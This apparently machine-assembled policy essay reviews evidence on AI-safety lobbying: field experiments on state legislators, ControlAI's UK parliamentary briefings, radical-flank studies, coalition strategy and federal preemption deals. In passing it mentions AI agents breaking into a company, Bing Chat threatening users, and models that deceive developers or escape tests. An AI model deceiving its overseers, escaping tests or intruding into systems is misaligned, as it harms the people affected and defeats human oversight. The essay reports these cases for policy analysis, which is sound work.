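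Rivalry with China also makes the bargain harder to strike. In June 2026 Brett Guthrie, who chaired the committee responsible for both the privacy bill and the FRONTIER Act, told a privacy hearing, "We're competing with China to innovate" (quoted in *US Privacy Bill Clash Over AI and Data Protection* (2026)). The Montreal Protocol was easier for DuPont to accept because it limited foreign producers as well as American ones. No treaty does this for AI, so an American developer can argue that a strict national law would help its Chinese competitors.

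AI also changes faster than the statutes in these cases did. NIH revised its guidelines about two and a half years after issuing them, whereas Congress took 25 years to remove the wording that had helped defeat the asbestos ban. An AI law with a similar requirement could constrain its regulator just as much. But guidelines like NIH's would probably have less force over AI, because private investors fund most frontier development and a government can't threaten to withdraw grants from companies it doesn't fund. Even in biomedicine, industry was spending $18.6 billion a year on research by 1995, compared with the federal government's $13.4 billion, according to Walters.

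### Hand-picked cases

The bargaining in these five cases is well documented, and they include both successes and failures, which makes comparison possible. But they are not a random sample. All of them centre on the United States, and most of the documents come from participants or critics with positions to defend. Cases from tobacco, nuclear power or banking might have led to different conclusions.

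Even this set of cases can be used to support almost any strategy. Advocates who want a deal with the companies can cite chemicals and ozone, while those who distrust such deals can cite the climate bill. Opponents of legislation can cite recombinant DNA, since Congress never passed a law and the feared epidemics didn't occur. The random sample of issues that Baumgartner and colleagues followed is a better guide to how often campaigns for change succeed, though it has less information on the terms of a bargain.

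Knowing how a fight ended also distorts explanations of it. Pooley accused Skocpol of hindsight bias for treating the campaign's lack of strong outside allies as something its leaders had intended. One could make a similar mistake about DuPont, whose change of position looks like shrewd planning now that its substitutes have sold well.

The climate campaigners had also relied on an analogy. In 1990, Congress created a trading system for the pollution that causes acid rain, with support from both parties, and it cut emissions more cheaply than expected. Skocpol argues that the campaigners tried to repeat that success, while health reformers studied why their own bill had failed in 1994. The acid rain system covered pollution from power plants, but the 2009 bill would have affected energy prices throughout the economy, and by then far fewer Republicans were willing to support environmental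 laws.

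## Does advocacy change what legislators do?

Advocacy can change how legislators vote, but the best evidence comes from experiments on state bills about subjects such as bullying and smoking. For AI, the evidence is limited to clicks on emails and signatures on a statement.

Because lobbyists mostly approach their allies, a legislator who meets a safety group and then votes for its bill might have voted for it anyway. Field experiments, like the earlier one on donors' access, avoid this problem because researchers randomly choose which legislators an advocate contacts.

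### Clicks and webinars

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports the experiment closest in subject to AI law, though the outcome it measured was the furthest from a vote. Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices in late 2021. Some offices received a story, such as that of Robert Williams, who was wrongfully arrested because of facial recognition. Others received expert information with a fact sheet, and a control group received only some background on the think tank. Each email also presented AI as either an issue of economic and international competition or an ethical issue.

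The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked through to further material or signed up for a webinar. Emails with stories raised engagement by 34 per cent compared with the control emails, and emails with expert information raised it by 28 per cent. The ethical emails did as well as the economic ones, and Schiff and Schiff say this held regardless of party.

These are relative increases, so their practical size depends on how many control offices engaged. If, hypothetically, 5 per cent did, stories would have raised the rate to 6.7 per cent, or about one more office in every 60. Also, the control email linked only to the think tank's website, which people may be less likely to click on than a story or a fact sheet.

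Clicking a link or registering for a webinar doesn't necessarily indicate support. An aide may open a fact sheet to find arguments against it, and a message that gets attention can still lose votes. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* that stories could reduce state legislators' support for childcare policies. Offices in states that had not yet passed an AI law engaged more, so some of the interest in 2021 may have come from the subject's novelty, which has since worn off.

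### Posts, cosponsors and votes

Other experiments asked legislators to take a public position. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments with real lobbyists in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018. In three of them, a lobbyist for colleges emailed about 200 legislators in a north-eastern state, asking them to post on Twitter in support of education funding. In two of these, every legislator received the request, but only some also received a page of research on the relevant programme. The research made no detectable difference. In the third, the control group received nothing, and no legislator in either group posted. Posting was too rare for the experiment to distinguish effective lobbying from ineffective lobbying.

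Legislators commit themselves more firmly when they add their names to a bill as cosponsors. In *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) describes briefing 76 state legislators while he worked for their veterans' caucus. For each legislator, he randomly chose four of 16 veterans' bills and explained what they would do and cost. Legislators cosponsored 13.5 per cent of the bills he had briefed them on and 8.1 per cent of the others. The briefings worked mainly on legislators who had often supported the same sponsor's other bills.

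The fourth experiment by Camp and colleagues took place in the same legislature a year later. A caucus staffer briefed some legislators, and an outside advocate, a disabled veteran with good contacts there, gave others the same information. The staffer's briefings raised cosponsorship by about 4 percentage points, after an adjustment for which bills he happened to cover. The advocate's briefings had no detectable effect, but his part of the experiment covered only 24 legislators and four bills for each, or 96 chances to win a cosponsor, so it could easily have missed a real gain of a few points.

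One of the bills in Zelizer's study had a drafting error, which he pointed out in his briefings. The sponsor corrected the error before the vote, but legislators whom Zelizer had told about it were still about 17 percentage points less likely to vote for the bill. This result comes from a single bill that he chose to examine after the fact, but it suggests that sponsors of an AI bill should check their definitions before they circulate a draft, because a later correction may not win back lost support.

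*Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (Butler and Nickerson, 2011) describes a 2008 experiment that surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about their governor's spending proposals, then sent a random half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted, so an AI safety group that tried this would lose votes in districts that disliked its bill. *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites* (Kalla, 2018) found that most state legislators did not care about learning public opinion, so the group would also have to deliver the results itself.

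The largest effects on votes came from constituents' messages. Bergan's *Contacting your legislator?* estimates that emails from constituents raised New Hampshire legislators' support for smoke-free workplace bills by 20 points on critical votes. *Writing Your Representatives*, an online review of this research, says that each legislator received only about three emails. Such a large effect from so few emails is more plausible in New Hampshire than in most states, because each legislator there represents only about 3,000 people.

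Bergan and Rick Cole ran a similar experiment in Michigan in 2011, with campaigners for an anti-bullying bill. A consulting firm phoned constituents, described the bill and put those who agreed through to their legislator's office. Legislators were randomly assigned to receive 22, 33, 65 or no calls. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan 2015) estimates that the calls made legislators 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. Assigning 33 or 65 calls had no greater effect than assigning 22.

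| Experiment | Who was contacted | Contact | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schiff and Schiff | Over 7,300 state legislative offices | Emails from an AI think tank | Clicks and webinar sign-ups | Up 34% (stories) and 28% (expert information) |
| Camp and colleagues, three experiments | About 200 legislators in each | Emails from lobbyists | Posts on Twitter | None detected |
| Camp and colleagues, one experiment | 81 legislators, 16 bills | Briefings by an advocate or a staffer | Cosponsorship | Advocate: none detected; staffer: about 4 points |
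| Zelizer | 76 legislators, 16 bills | Briefings by caucus staff | Cosponsorship | About 5 points |
| Butler and Nickerson | Half of New Mexico's legislators | Poll results for their district | Votes | Towards local opinion |
| Bergan, New Hampshire | State legislators | About three constituent emails each | Votes | 20 points |
| Bergan, Michigan | State legislators | 22 to 65 constituent calls each | Final vote | 11 to 12 points |

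### Why the results differ

Legislators may care most about who is speaking. The staffer and the veteran gave them the same facts, but only the staffer had an effect. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators are cautious about information from lobbyists. They also cite an experiment by Alan Yan in which a call from an interest group's employee made no difference, but there was some evidence that constituents' calls did. If the speaker matters this much, a safety group might do better to brief committee staff, who can pass on what they learn, than to brief every member itself.

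The effect of advocacy also depends on what legislators are asked to do. They have to vote on a bill that reaches the floor, so a message only has to affect how they vote. Posting about a bill or cosponsoring it takes extra effort, and most legislators do neither most of the time. Lobbyists may also have more influence while sponsors are still drafting a bill. Hall and Deardorff's theory, which treats lobbying as help for allies, predicts this, but in these experiments the bills were largely finished when the lobbyists made contact.

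Bergan warns that messages from constituents would probably matter less on issues that are better known or that divide the parties. The Michigan bill was neither prominent nor clearly partisan. A frontier AI bill might have been similar in 2021, but by late 2026 legislators had read about AI agents breaking into a company and had seen AI money spent in elections.

Results from state legislatures may not carry over to Congress. *Writing Your Representatives* cites an estimate that congressional offices received 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week in 2013. It estimates that changing the result of one vote in Congress would take about 2.2 million messages (plausible range 810,000 to 17 million). This estimate scales up the two state experiments by population and assumes that each message adds a little to the effect, but in Michigan, 65 calls had no more effect than 22. The Public Affairs Council's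 *High-Volume Messaging ‘No Longer Works’* also reports that the political scientist John Cluverius found that the number of lobbying messages had no effect on how legislators responded. A campaign should therefore probably spread a few messages across many offices instead of sending thousands to one.

These experiments also provide little evidence about the people who most often stop a bill. Camp and colleagues excluded some party leaders because the lobbyist had to contact them anyway, and in one experiment also excluded important committee leaders. Illinois's House passed its frontier AI law by 110 to 0, so a shift of 12 points among ordinary members would not have changed the outcome. In California and New York, the governor was the obstacle, and in Congress it has often been a committee chair. Donors get to see more senior people than other constituents do, but none of these experiments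 tested what persuades a governor to sign a bill or a committee chair to give it a vote.

### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

ControlAI, which campaigns to stop anyone from developing superintelligent AI, has tried to persuade legislators one at a time. It began with no contacts in the British Parliament. Staff emailed politicians who had shown no particular interest in AI and kept following up until they got a reply.

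García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes ControlAI's 45-minute briefings, which two people from the group usually attended. They started with a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and showed the politician the list of scientists and company heads who had signed it, so the politician did not have to take a campaigner's word for the danger. They then explained that even developers don't fully understand how AI systems work, and compared AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, which companies must show to be safe. They also brought press cuttings and polls as evidence that the public cared.

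At the end, they asked the politician to support a public statement and to suggest a colleague who might be interested. The statement repeats the experts' warning about extinction and says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security. It calls on the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems, but doesn't name a bill or ask for the ban that ControlAI wants.

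By ControlAI's own figures, García Martínez briefed more than 70 parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, and about one in three agreed to support the statement. Andrea (2026), writing for the group, reports more than 110 supporters by early 2026 and a success rate of about one in two. Ahmed's *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (2026) gives a total of more than 125 supporters in July.

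Those rates cover only politicians who agreed to a meeting, who were probably more open to the argument than those who declined. ControlAI approached all UK lawmakers, so the share of all lawmakers who signed is a more conservative measure. It was about 9 per cent in May 2026.

The rise from one in three to one in two may reflect better briefings, more news coverage of AI, or spreading support. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, favours the last explanation. She says growth sped up after 40 to 50 politicians had signed, because supporters introduced their colleagues and others felt safer joining them.

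There is some experimental evidence that legislators influence their colleagues. Zelizer found that briefing a legislator also made those who shared an office with that legislator more likely to cosponsor the bill. This effect was nearly 80 per cent as large as that of briefing them directly, but it occurred only with bills that reached the floor. Coppock (2015), in *Information Spillovers*, reanalysed the New Mexico experiment and concluded that legislators had passed the poll results on to one another, which made the total effect about twice as large. A year later, Coppock found a coding error and withdrew the conclusion for lack of evidence. Legislators may well influence their colleagues, but nobody has shown that this happens at the scale ControlAI describes.

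Andrea reports that by March 2026 ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers across several countries and staff in more than 90 US congressional offices. It had one employee each in Canada and Germany, where it had briefed more than 100 lawmakers. ControlAI also says its work led to hearings on superintelligence in the Canadian Parliament, at which two of its staff testified. A hearing puts evidence on the record, but legislators can hold one without supporting any bill.

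Online tools have played a smaller part in the British campaign. By May 2026, the group's UK subscribers had sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which it estimates won five to ten supporters. That is at least 1,000 emails per signature, compared with three emails per legislator in New Hampshire. Signing a statement about extinction differs from voting on workplace smoking, but the gap in these figures is another reason to doubt that the New Hampshire result would hold elsewhere.

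### Eight other campaigns

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other UK campaigns. They concluded that ControlAI had recruited parliamentarians at or near the fastest rate in the group, with only about three people working on Parliament. Both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded and which collaborates with ControlAI, and they let ControlAI comment on a draft. They disclosed these ties and asked for criticism.

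Of the 125 supporters counted, 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures and could not vote on a UK law. The other 93 were split almost equally between the House of Commons and the House of Lords, so about 46 were MPs. Counting only MPs makes ControlAI's rate look less unusual.

| Campaign | What it wanted | MPs who signed | Months | MPs per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, from 2005 | A climate change law | 412 | 42 | 9.8 |
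| People's Pledge, from 2011 | A referendum on EU membership | 87 | 12 | 7.3 |
| Zero Hour, from 2020 | A climate and nature law | 192 | 66 | 2.9 |
| ControlAI, from 2024 | Binding AI regulation | About 46 | 16 | 2.9 |

ControlAI's rate may be slightly lower still, since the comparison counts from December 2024, while García Martínez says the briefings began that September. But it is harder to win support on a new subject. The People's Pledge could draw on widespread Eurosceptic feeling and a sympathetic press, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days of its launch. MPs who supported the Big Ask signed a parliamentary motion, which committed them to little. Getting 46 MPs to support a statement that mentions extinction, with a small staff, is still a good result.

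The other campaigns are hard to compare with ControlAI's. One recruited local councillors, and another collected pledges from voters. The comparison also includes only campaigns that were well known and fairly successful. Many others must have disappeared after collecting a few dozen signatures, and without them nobody can tell how often a good start leads to a law.

### From a signature to a law

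The same comparison shows that signatures can fail to lead to legislation. Zero Hour had gathered 246 supporters across both Houses, about twice ControlAI's total, but the comparison credits it with no law. The Big Ask did get a law. The government put a climate bill in its programme 18 months after the campaign began, and the bill became law in November 2008. By then, around 200,000 people had written to their MPs, more than 100 organisations had joined the coalition, and nearly two-thirds of MPs had signed, compared with about 7 per cent for ControlAI's statement.

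ControlAI's supporters have taken further steps in Parliament. In January 2026, members of the House of Lords discussed superintelligence in two debates, one of them about an international moratorium. In March, Alex Sobel, the MP behind the later bill to ban superintelligence, proposed an amendment to a government cybersecurity bill, with 11 co-sponsors from three parties. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The Commons had not considered it by early May.

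Each of these steps requires more of politicians than the one before. Signing a statement requires little of an MP beyond some explaining. A speech in a debate goes on the record but decides nothing. Voting for an amendment that ministers oppose can mean defying one's party. Even a large group of willing MPs can't force the government to introduce a bill. Supporters may also want different laws. Luciana Berger, a member of the Lords who leads the campaign, told Ahmed that success would include serious investment in British AI as well as guardrails.

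ControlAI has also had little contact with ministers, who decide whether a bill is introduced. For late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza and the co-author found records of about 530 ministerial meetings on AI with industry or its allies, and about one with ControlAI. These figures are not directly comparable, because ControlAI has mostly met backbenchers and a minister's meeting with a company may have nothing to do with regulation. But most of the campaign's effort has been directed outside the cabinet, which has been the main veto point for a British frontier AI bill.

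### A better test

ControlAI could test its own briefings fairly cheaply. In a country where it is just starting, it could list every legislator and randomly choose whom to invite in the first six months, leaving the others until later. Researchers would then compare everyone invited, including those who refused a meeting, with everyone not yet invited. This would remove the bias from counting only legislators who accepted. The researchers would track speeches, parliamentary questions, cosponsorships and votes as well as signatures, and announce before the test began which of these mattered most.

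The number of legislators the study would need depends on the size of the effect. Suppose 10 per cent of MPs would support an AI bill without an invitation, and an invitation raised this to 20 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, researchers would need about 200 MPs in each group, which the 650-member Commons could supply. If the invitation raised support only to 15 per cent, they would need almost 700 in each group. American state legislatures together have enough members for that, and many of them consider AI bills every year. Invited legislators might also talk to colleagues in the other group, which would hide part of the effect. Assigning whole offices or regional delegations to the same group would reduce this problem but require a larger sample.

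Experiments that randomly assign legislators to briefings can't show whether briefings produce laws, because each bill has only one outcome for the whole chamber. Researchers would have to assign bills at random instead. Zelizer did this in another study, in which a bipartisan caucus of new members drew bills at random to discuss at its meetings. Those bills gained more cosponsors and votes, and the gains were largest among members of the party opposite the sponsor's. The AI caucus in the US House could do the same with the AI bills its members introduce, but it would take several years to collect enough bills because so few reach a vote.

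## How much should advocates ask for, and with whom?

Advocates of rules for frontier AI disagree about whether to ask for a modest law or a drastic one, and whether to campaign with groups that have other complaints about AI. Most of the evidence on both questions comes from campaigns for other causes, so some of the argument has to rest on reasoning and a few AI bills.

### Laws that gather evidence

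Advocates who ask for something modest can answer the common objection that nobody has proved the danger. Governor Newsom raised a version of this objection when he vetoed SB 1047. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a shortage of evidence is a reason to pass some laws sooner. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a nutrition label is process. Weak evidence may justify delaying the ban, but people need the label to find out what they are eating.

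Casper and colleagues list 15 process rules, none of which depends on which AI risk a legislator takes seriously. Developers would have to:

- register frontier models with the government
- let an outside body assess a model's risks
- document how much computing power they use, and where
- record whether they have a procedure for shutting a system down
- report serious incidents promptly

Courts could also compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors, which would give each company a reason to keep up with the others.

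Developers have little reason to produce this evidence unprompted. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers often advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because an opponent could use the document in court.

Casper and colleagues counted that in February 2025 the EU had nine of the 15 rules in full and five in part, while the United States had only one in full, a government AI institute. American states have since enacted several others, including incident reporting and registration, so requests of this size can succeed.

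Some academics want strong evidence before governments adopt far-reaching AI rules. Casper and colleagues complain that five of the 17 signatories to one such appeal had undisclosed ties to companies. But the signatories also called for incident reporting and a registry, so the two sides disagree mainly about how much evidence a ban would need.

Companies may fear that reporting rules will lead to bans. Casper and colleagues accept that this could happen, but only if the reported information persuaded legislators. That is a fair answer to a legislator, but it also gives companies a reason to oppose reporting rules now.

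### Does a small law lead to a larger one?

Supporters of small laws expect them to build government capacity. For example, an agency that receives incident reports has to hire people who can understand them, and those people could later run a licensing system. Critics worry that small laws use up political attention, since legislators who have just passed an AI law may feel that they have dealt with AI. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) describe a related danger among campaigners. If groups agree too early on policy X, they may never have the discussion that would have led them all to prefer policy Y.

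The state laws support both views. Illinois built on California's modest law by adding an audit requirement, but New York's Governor Hochul used the text of the same law to replace much of a stronger bill. Without the California text, she would have had to write a weaker version herself or accept more of the original bill.

Whether to pursue a smaller law first can depend on how much more the larger law is worth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disclosure law has a 0.5 chance of passing and a licensing law a 0.04 chance, but that passing the disclosure law would cut the licensing law's chance to 0.02 because legislators would lose interest. A campaign that tried for disclosure and then licensing would have a 0.5 chance of getting disclosure and a 0.03 chance of getting licensing. A campaign that tried only for licensing would have a 0.04 chance of getting it, so it would do better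 only if licensing were worth more than 50 times as much as disclosure. Someone who thinks licensing would prevent human extinction could easily believe that, so people who seem to disagree about tactics may actually disagree about the size of the risk.

Advocates can also describe the full risk while asking for less than they ultimately want. According to García Martínez, when ControlAI first showed its statement to parliamentary staff and MPs, they predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". More than 100 parliamentarians later signed it. But the statement asked only for binding regulation, and ControlAI began arguing for a ban as politicians came to understand the issue. García Martínez also advises campaigners to decide which parts of a policy are essential and concede the rest. Someone who wants a price on carbon, for example, might accept either a tax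 or a trading system. Her experience is therefore better evidence for being candid about the danger than for opening with a drastic demand.

Advocates of a modest bill may not need to argue that AI could cause a catastrophe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August in which people recorded their reactions as they listened to messages about AI. Participants supported six measures, including incident reports and an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Warnings from the heads of AI companies persuaded liberals but not conservatives, while an account of the Hugging Face intrusion worked much better. Conservatives also preferred specific measures to "more regulation". These results can suggest what advocates might say, but a few small focus groups can't measure public opinion.

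### Do drastic demands help moderates?

Another argument for drastic demands is that they make other groups look reasonable. Researchers call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested the idea in two experiments with 2,772 people, one on animal rights and one on climate change.

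In the climate experiment, participants read about a group called Climate Action Today. The researchers randomly varied its goal and tactics. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and rated how much they supported it. The table shows average support for the moderate group.

| Goal of the first group | It marched peacefully | It damaged property and attacked cars |
|---|---|---|
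| Phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating within 15 years | 68.4 | 73.5 |
| End all use of fossil fuels within a year | 70.2 | 72.8 |

In one experiment, a radical group's tactics raised support for the moderate group by about 4 points, but its radical goal made no detectable difference. Radical tactics also raised support for the moderate group in the animal rights experiment, where a radical goal made people identify slightly more with that group but did not increase their support for it. The effect of tactics was small in both experiments, at about 0.14 standard deviations. The radical group itself lost support whenever its goal or tactics became more extreme.

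This counts against the argument that demanding a pause helps an audit bill, because a pause is a radical goal and most AI protest so far has been peaceful. The experiments also don't show that the demand does harm, since support for climate policy in general did not fall. But the participants were members of the public who read about both groups within minutes. A legislator or company may respond differently, because a drastic bill that might pass can make a milder one worth accepting. Some companies accepted SB 53 after fighting SB 1047, though they may have had other reasons.

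Other research on radical tactics is mixed:

- Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, in *The Radical Flank*, ran two experiments, with 485 and 455 people. A radical flank raised support for moderates in the first, and lowered support for the radicals in the second.
- *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* reports three experiments in which tactics such as blocking traffic reduced support for the cause itself.
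- Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes an experiment in which extreme protests cost the protesters support but made people more concerned about climate change.
- Vandeweerdt, in *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, used 100 real news articles about British protests. The results are preliminary.

No published experiment seems to have tested radical flanks in AI activism. *Go Mobilize*, which drew lessons from protests against genetically modified crops, noted in 2023 that nobody had done significant research on whether AI protests work. Social Change Lab's *How to mobilize people on AI risk* sought $52,750 for experiments on messages about AI risk, which would fill part of the gap. A direct test could copy the design of Simpson and colleagues, using one group that wants a pause and another that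 wants audits, and ask participants about a bill requiring audits as well as about the groups.

### One measure, different reasons

Even a modest bill needs supporters, and many of the people who distrust AI companies have never thought about catastrophic risk. Advocates can still work with them through what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an *incompletely theorised agreement*, in which people agree on a particular decision while leaving their deeper reasons unsettled. For example, governments with very different philosophies could all accept the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

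Stix and Maas argued that AI researchers could support the same policies for different reasons, since some worried about present harms such as biased algorithms and others about more powerful future systems. They think such an agreement suits urgent practical problems when the underlying dispute won't end soon. One of their examples is disinformation, which people can oppose to protect the next election or to keep society able to handle later dangers.

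Stix and Maas also warn that an agreement can break down when a new question exposes the old differences. Or it can be so vague that it commits nobody to anything, as with a principle that developers should act responsibly. They consider a vague agreement the worst outcome, because the groups stop discussing their differences and get no policy in return.

Incident reporting is a good test because many groups could support it. The table gives a plausible position for each type of group, inferred from the group's general aims and not from any published platform.

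| Group | Incidents it would most want reported | Who should see the reports | Where it would part from the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour unions | AI systems that wrongly dismiss workers or cause injuries | Workers and unions | Wants employers to report, as well as developers |
| Child-safety groups | Chatbots that encourage self-harm or sexualise children | Parents and the public | Wants families to be able to use the reports in court |
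| National-security groups | Theft of a model, or its use in a cyberattack or weapons project | Security agencies, in confidence | Fears that publication would help an enemy |
| Catastrophic-risk groups | Models that deceive their developers or escape a test, even if nobody is hurt | A technical agency, within days | Wants unreleased models and near misses covered |

All four could endorse the sentence "AI companies must report serious incidents", but they would disagree about how to define "serious". Illinois's definition of catastrophic risk, for example, sets far too high a bar for a child-safety group concerned about a chatbot harming a single child.

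A drafter could settle some of this with separate lists of incidents, each with its own deadline, and a public summary alongside a confidential report. But each list may add new opponents. If employers had to report, the bill would affect businesses across the economy, as Colorado's 2024 law did, not just a handful of developers.

The partners would also care about different clauses. After the Hugging Face intrusion, a catastrophic-risk group would insist that the bill cover internal tests of unreleased models. Unions and child-safety groups would gain little from that clause, so they would have good reason to drop it if a company offered to support the bill in return.

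### The case against popular allies

In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, Anton Leicht argues that when a bill is close to passing, negotiators cut any clause whose supporters lack real leverage. He doubts that other groups would risk their own gains to save a frontier safety clause. Connecticut's 2026 law, which kept the whistleblower protections but dropped the main safety duties, is consistent with this.

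His wider objection is to building a popular movement for AI safety. In September 2025, Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, gave several reasons why it might backfire:

- Useful AI policies change with the technology, but a movement finds it hard to drop a demand that its members joined to support.
- Road-safety campaigners can count deaths and change their demands accordingly. AI safety has no such measure, so anti-corporate or environmental aims could take over.
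- Politicians respond to public concern partly because it looks spontaneous, and they may dismiss it if they learn that safety donors paid to organise it.
- Opponents can blame moderate experts for the excesses of protesters, especially if both have the same donors.

The last point also limits any benefit from a radical flank. Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates if the public sees the two groups as clearly separate, but thinks the public is unlikely to do so in AI safety. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit could shrink or reverse if opponents convinced people that the two groups were the same.

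Leicht wants safety advocates to work with others, and he recommends narrow organisations that really represent particular people, such as artists or workers. He praises Encode, a youth group that made progress by working on laws against child sexual abuse material. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* gives another reason to stay narrow. Advocates can't avoid the politics of licensing or treaties, but each unrelated opinion they express on immigration or the Middle East makes them less credible to people who disagree. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered survey experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. According to its subtitle, politicising AI reduces the potential for mobilisation, which should worry anyone planning a mass campaign.

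The main argument for a broad movement is that it can draw more people. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* proposes a coalition against the concentration of power, with organisers who talk to people in unions and churches. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* describes an early attempt at a broad alliance, a 2026 march in London by PauseAI, which wants a halt to frontier development, and Pull the Plug, which wants binding citizens' assemblies on AI. About 300 people attended at the peak, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the previous summer. Some feared extinction, some were illustrators worried about their work, and others opposed data centres. They agreed that AI should slow down, but a legislature would have to decide what to slow and how before it could enact that.

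The 2026 election partly bears out Leicht's fear that the wrong laws would pass. Opposition to data centres produced local restrictions, which may please residents but don't make models safer. However, he underestimated how much a visible incident could help. He doubted that warning shots would make up for how little attention frontier safety gets, but the Hugging Face intrusion gave members of Congress a new argument for frontier safety bills. They haven't passed one, so he may still be right about the result.

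### Trading state laws for federal duties

Advocates face their hardest choice of allies when Congress offers federal safety rules in exchange for overriding state laws. Leicht favours such a deal if the federal duties are narrow but strong. He would let Congress override a fairly broad set of state AI laws in return for at least some light testing before release, or rules for frontier companies as a whole. Copying California's law into federal law would not be enough, because safety groups already have that law.

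He argues that advocates of faster development and advocates of safety will both lose influence as voters pay more attention to jobs and children, so they should settle with each other early. A deal would also free money they would otherwise spend fighting each other in elections.

Many people on both sides of the preemption debate accept the basic idea of replacing some state AI laws with federal rules. According to *Friendly Fire*, most people in AI safety would prefer a coherent federal framework. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026) describes a consensus that Congress should not override state laws without national rules to replace them. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, adds that preemption will need votes from both parties. The two sides disagree about what the federal rules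 should contain and how much state law they should displace. The blogger thezvi, in *The Federal AI Policy Framework*, rejected the White House's proposal because it would override the most important state laws and put "essentially nothing" in their place. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the Great American AI Act draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but judged it harmful overall because it displaced too much state law.

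Frontier developers have the most to gain from a deal, since they would follow one set of rules. A catastrophic-risk group might accept a deal if the federal rules were stronger than state rules. Unions and child-safety groups would be much harder to persuade, because they could lose state laws they care about and get in return duties that address someone else's concern. During the attempt to add preemption to the 2025 defence bill, LawAI, a legal research organisation, doubted that any deal could satisfy industry and all the other interest groups.

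Leicht admits that a failed deal would hurt safety groups, since their partners would learn that they had been willing to trade away other people's protections. He therefore wants the early talks to be private. Privacy protects the negotiators only until someone leaks the talks, and a union that felt betrayed would have even less reason to defend a safety clause later.

For a group that cares only about frontier risk, the June 2026 draft looks better than its reception suggests. Its audits and penalties were stricter than any state's, and accepting it would mainly have meant giving up laws that other states had not yet passed. The group should have refused if it expected many more states to follow Illinois, but it had good reason to accept if it expected few to.

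Leicht also warned against waiting for the midterms, because he expected the politics to get worse for both sides. Trahan's November outline gave safety groups better terms, but Obernolte had not agreed to it, and Leicht was right that a Democratic bill would still have trouble passing the Senate.

### When each approach makes sense

A modest bill is the better choice when one hesitant official can stop it and objects that there is too little evidence. It also suits a state with no agency that could run anything larger. Sponsors can reduce the risk that it crowds out better laws by setting a date to review whether its duties are strong enough, though opponents could use the review to weaken them.

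A drastic demand makes more sense for people who think that little time is left or that anything smaller would barely reduce the danger. It also has fewer downsides for an organisation that doesn't need to negotiate with companies or hold together a group of cautious legislators. The same organisation would find it hard to demand a ban in public while bargaining over audit deadlines in private.

Broad coalitions are probably strongest when they are trying to stop something. The proposed moratorium on state AI laws threatened each group's preferred bill, so groups with little in common could oppose it together. Writing a new law requires them to choose between their priorities. A smaller coalition is therefore better suited to drafting a technical bill, and it can invite others to support the finished text if it includes something they want. Judging by the climate coalition of 2009, this smaller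 group should not consist mainly of companies and experts.

Both sides will agree to a trade over state law only if they expect worse terms later, and in June 2026 Democrats did not. The election and any further state laws give companies more reason to settle, but companies can still rely on Trump to veto a bill they dislike. *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* suggests that the White House's unpredictable attempts to block the release of frontier models also put pressure on companies. If those attempts continue, a developer might prefer a strict law with clear procedures to an administration that can stop its product without explaining why.

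## Could a licensing law, a pause or a ban pass?

A licensing law, a pause or a ban is very unlikely to become federal law before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. He opposes all three, and none has nearly enough Republican support to override a veto. A narrow power to stop a dangerous model in an emergency is more likely to become law, because members of both parties and one frontier developer have proposed versions of it.

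The table shows where the main federal proposals stood in early December 2026.

| Measure | Main text | Supporters | Furthest stage | First veto point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | The Blumenthal–Hawley framework of 2023 and their testing bill of 2025 | One senator from each party | Sent to committee | Chair of Senate Commerce |
| Power to halt a model | AI Kill Switch Act, FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's draft | Members of both parties, safety groups, Anthropic (for its own draft) | Sent to committee | Chairs of the House committees |
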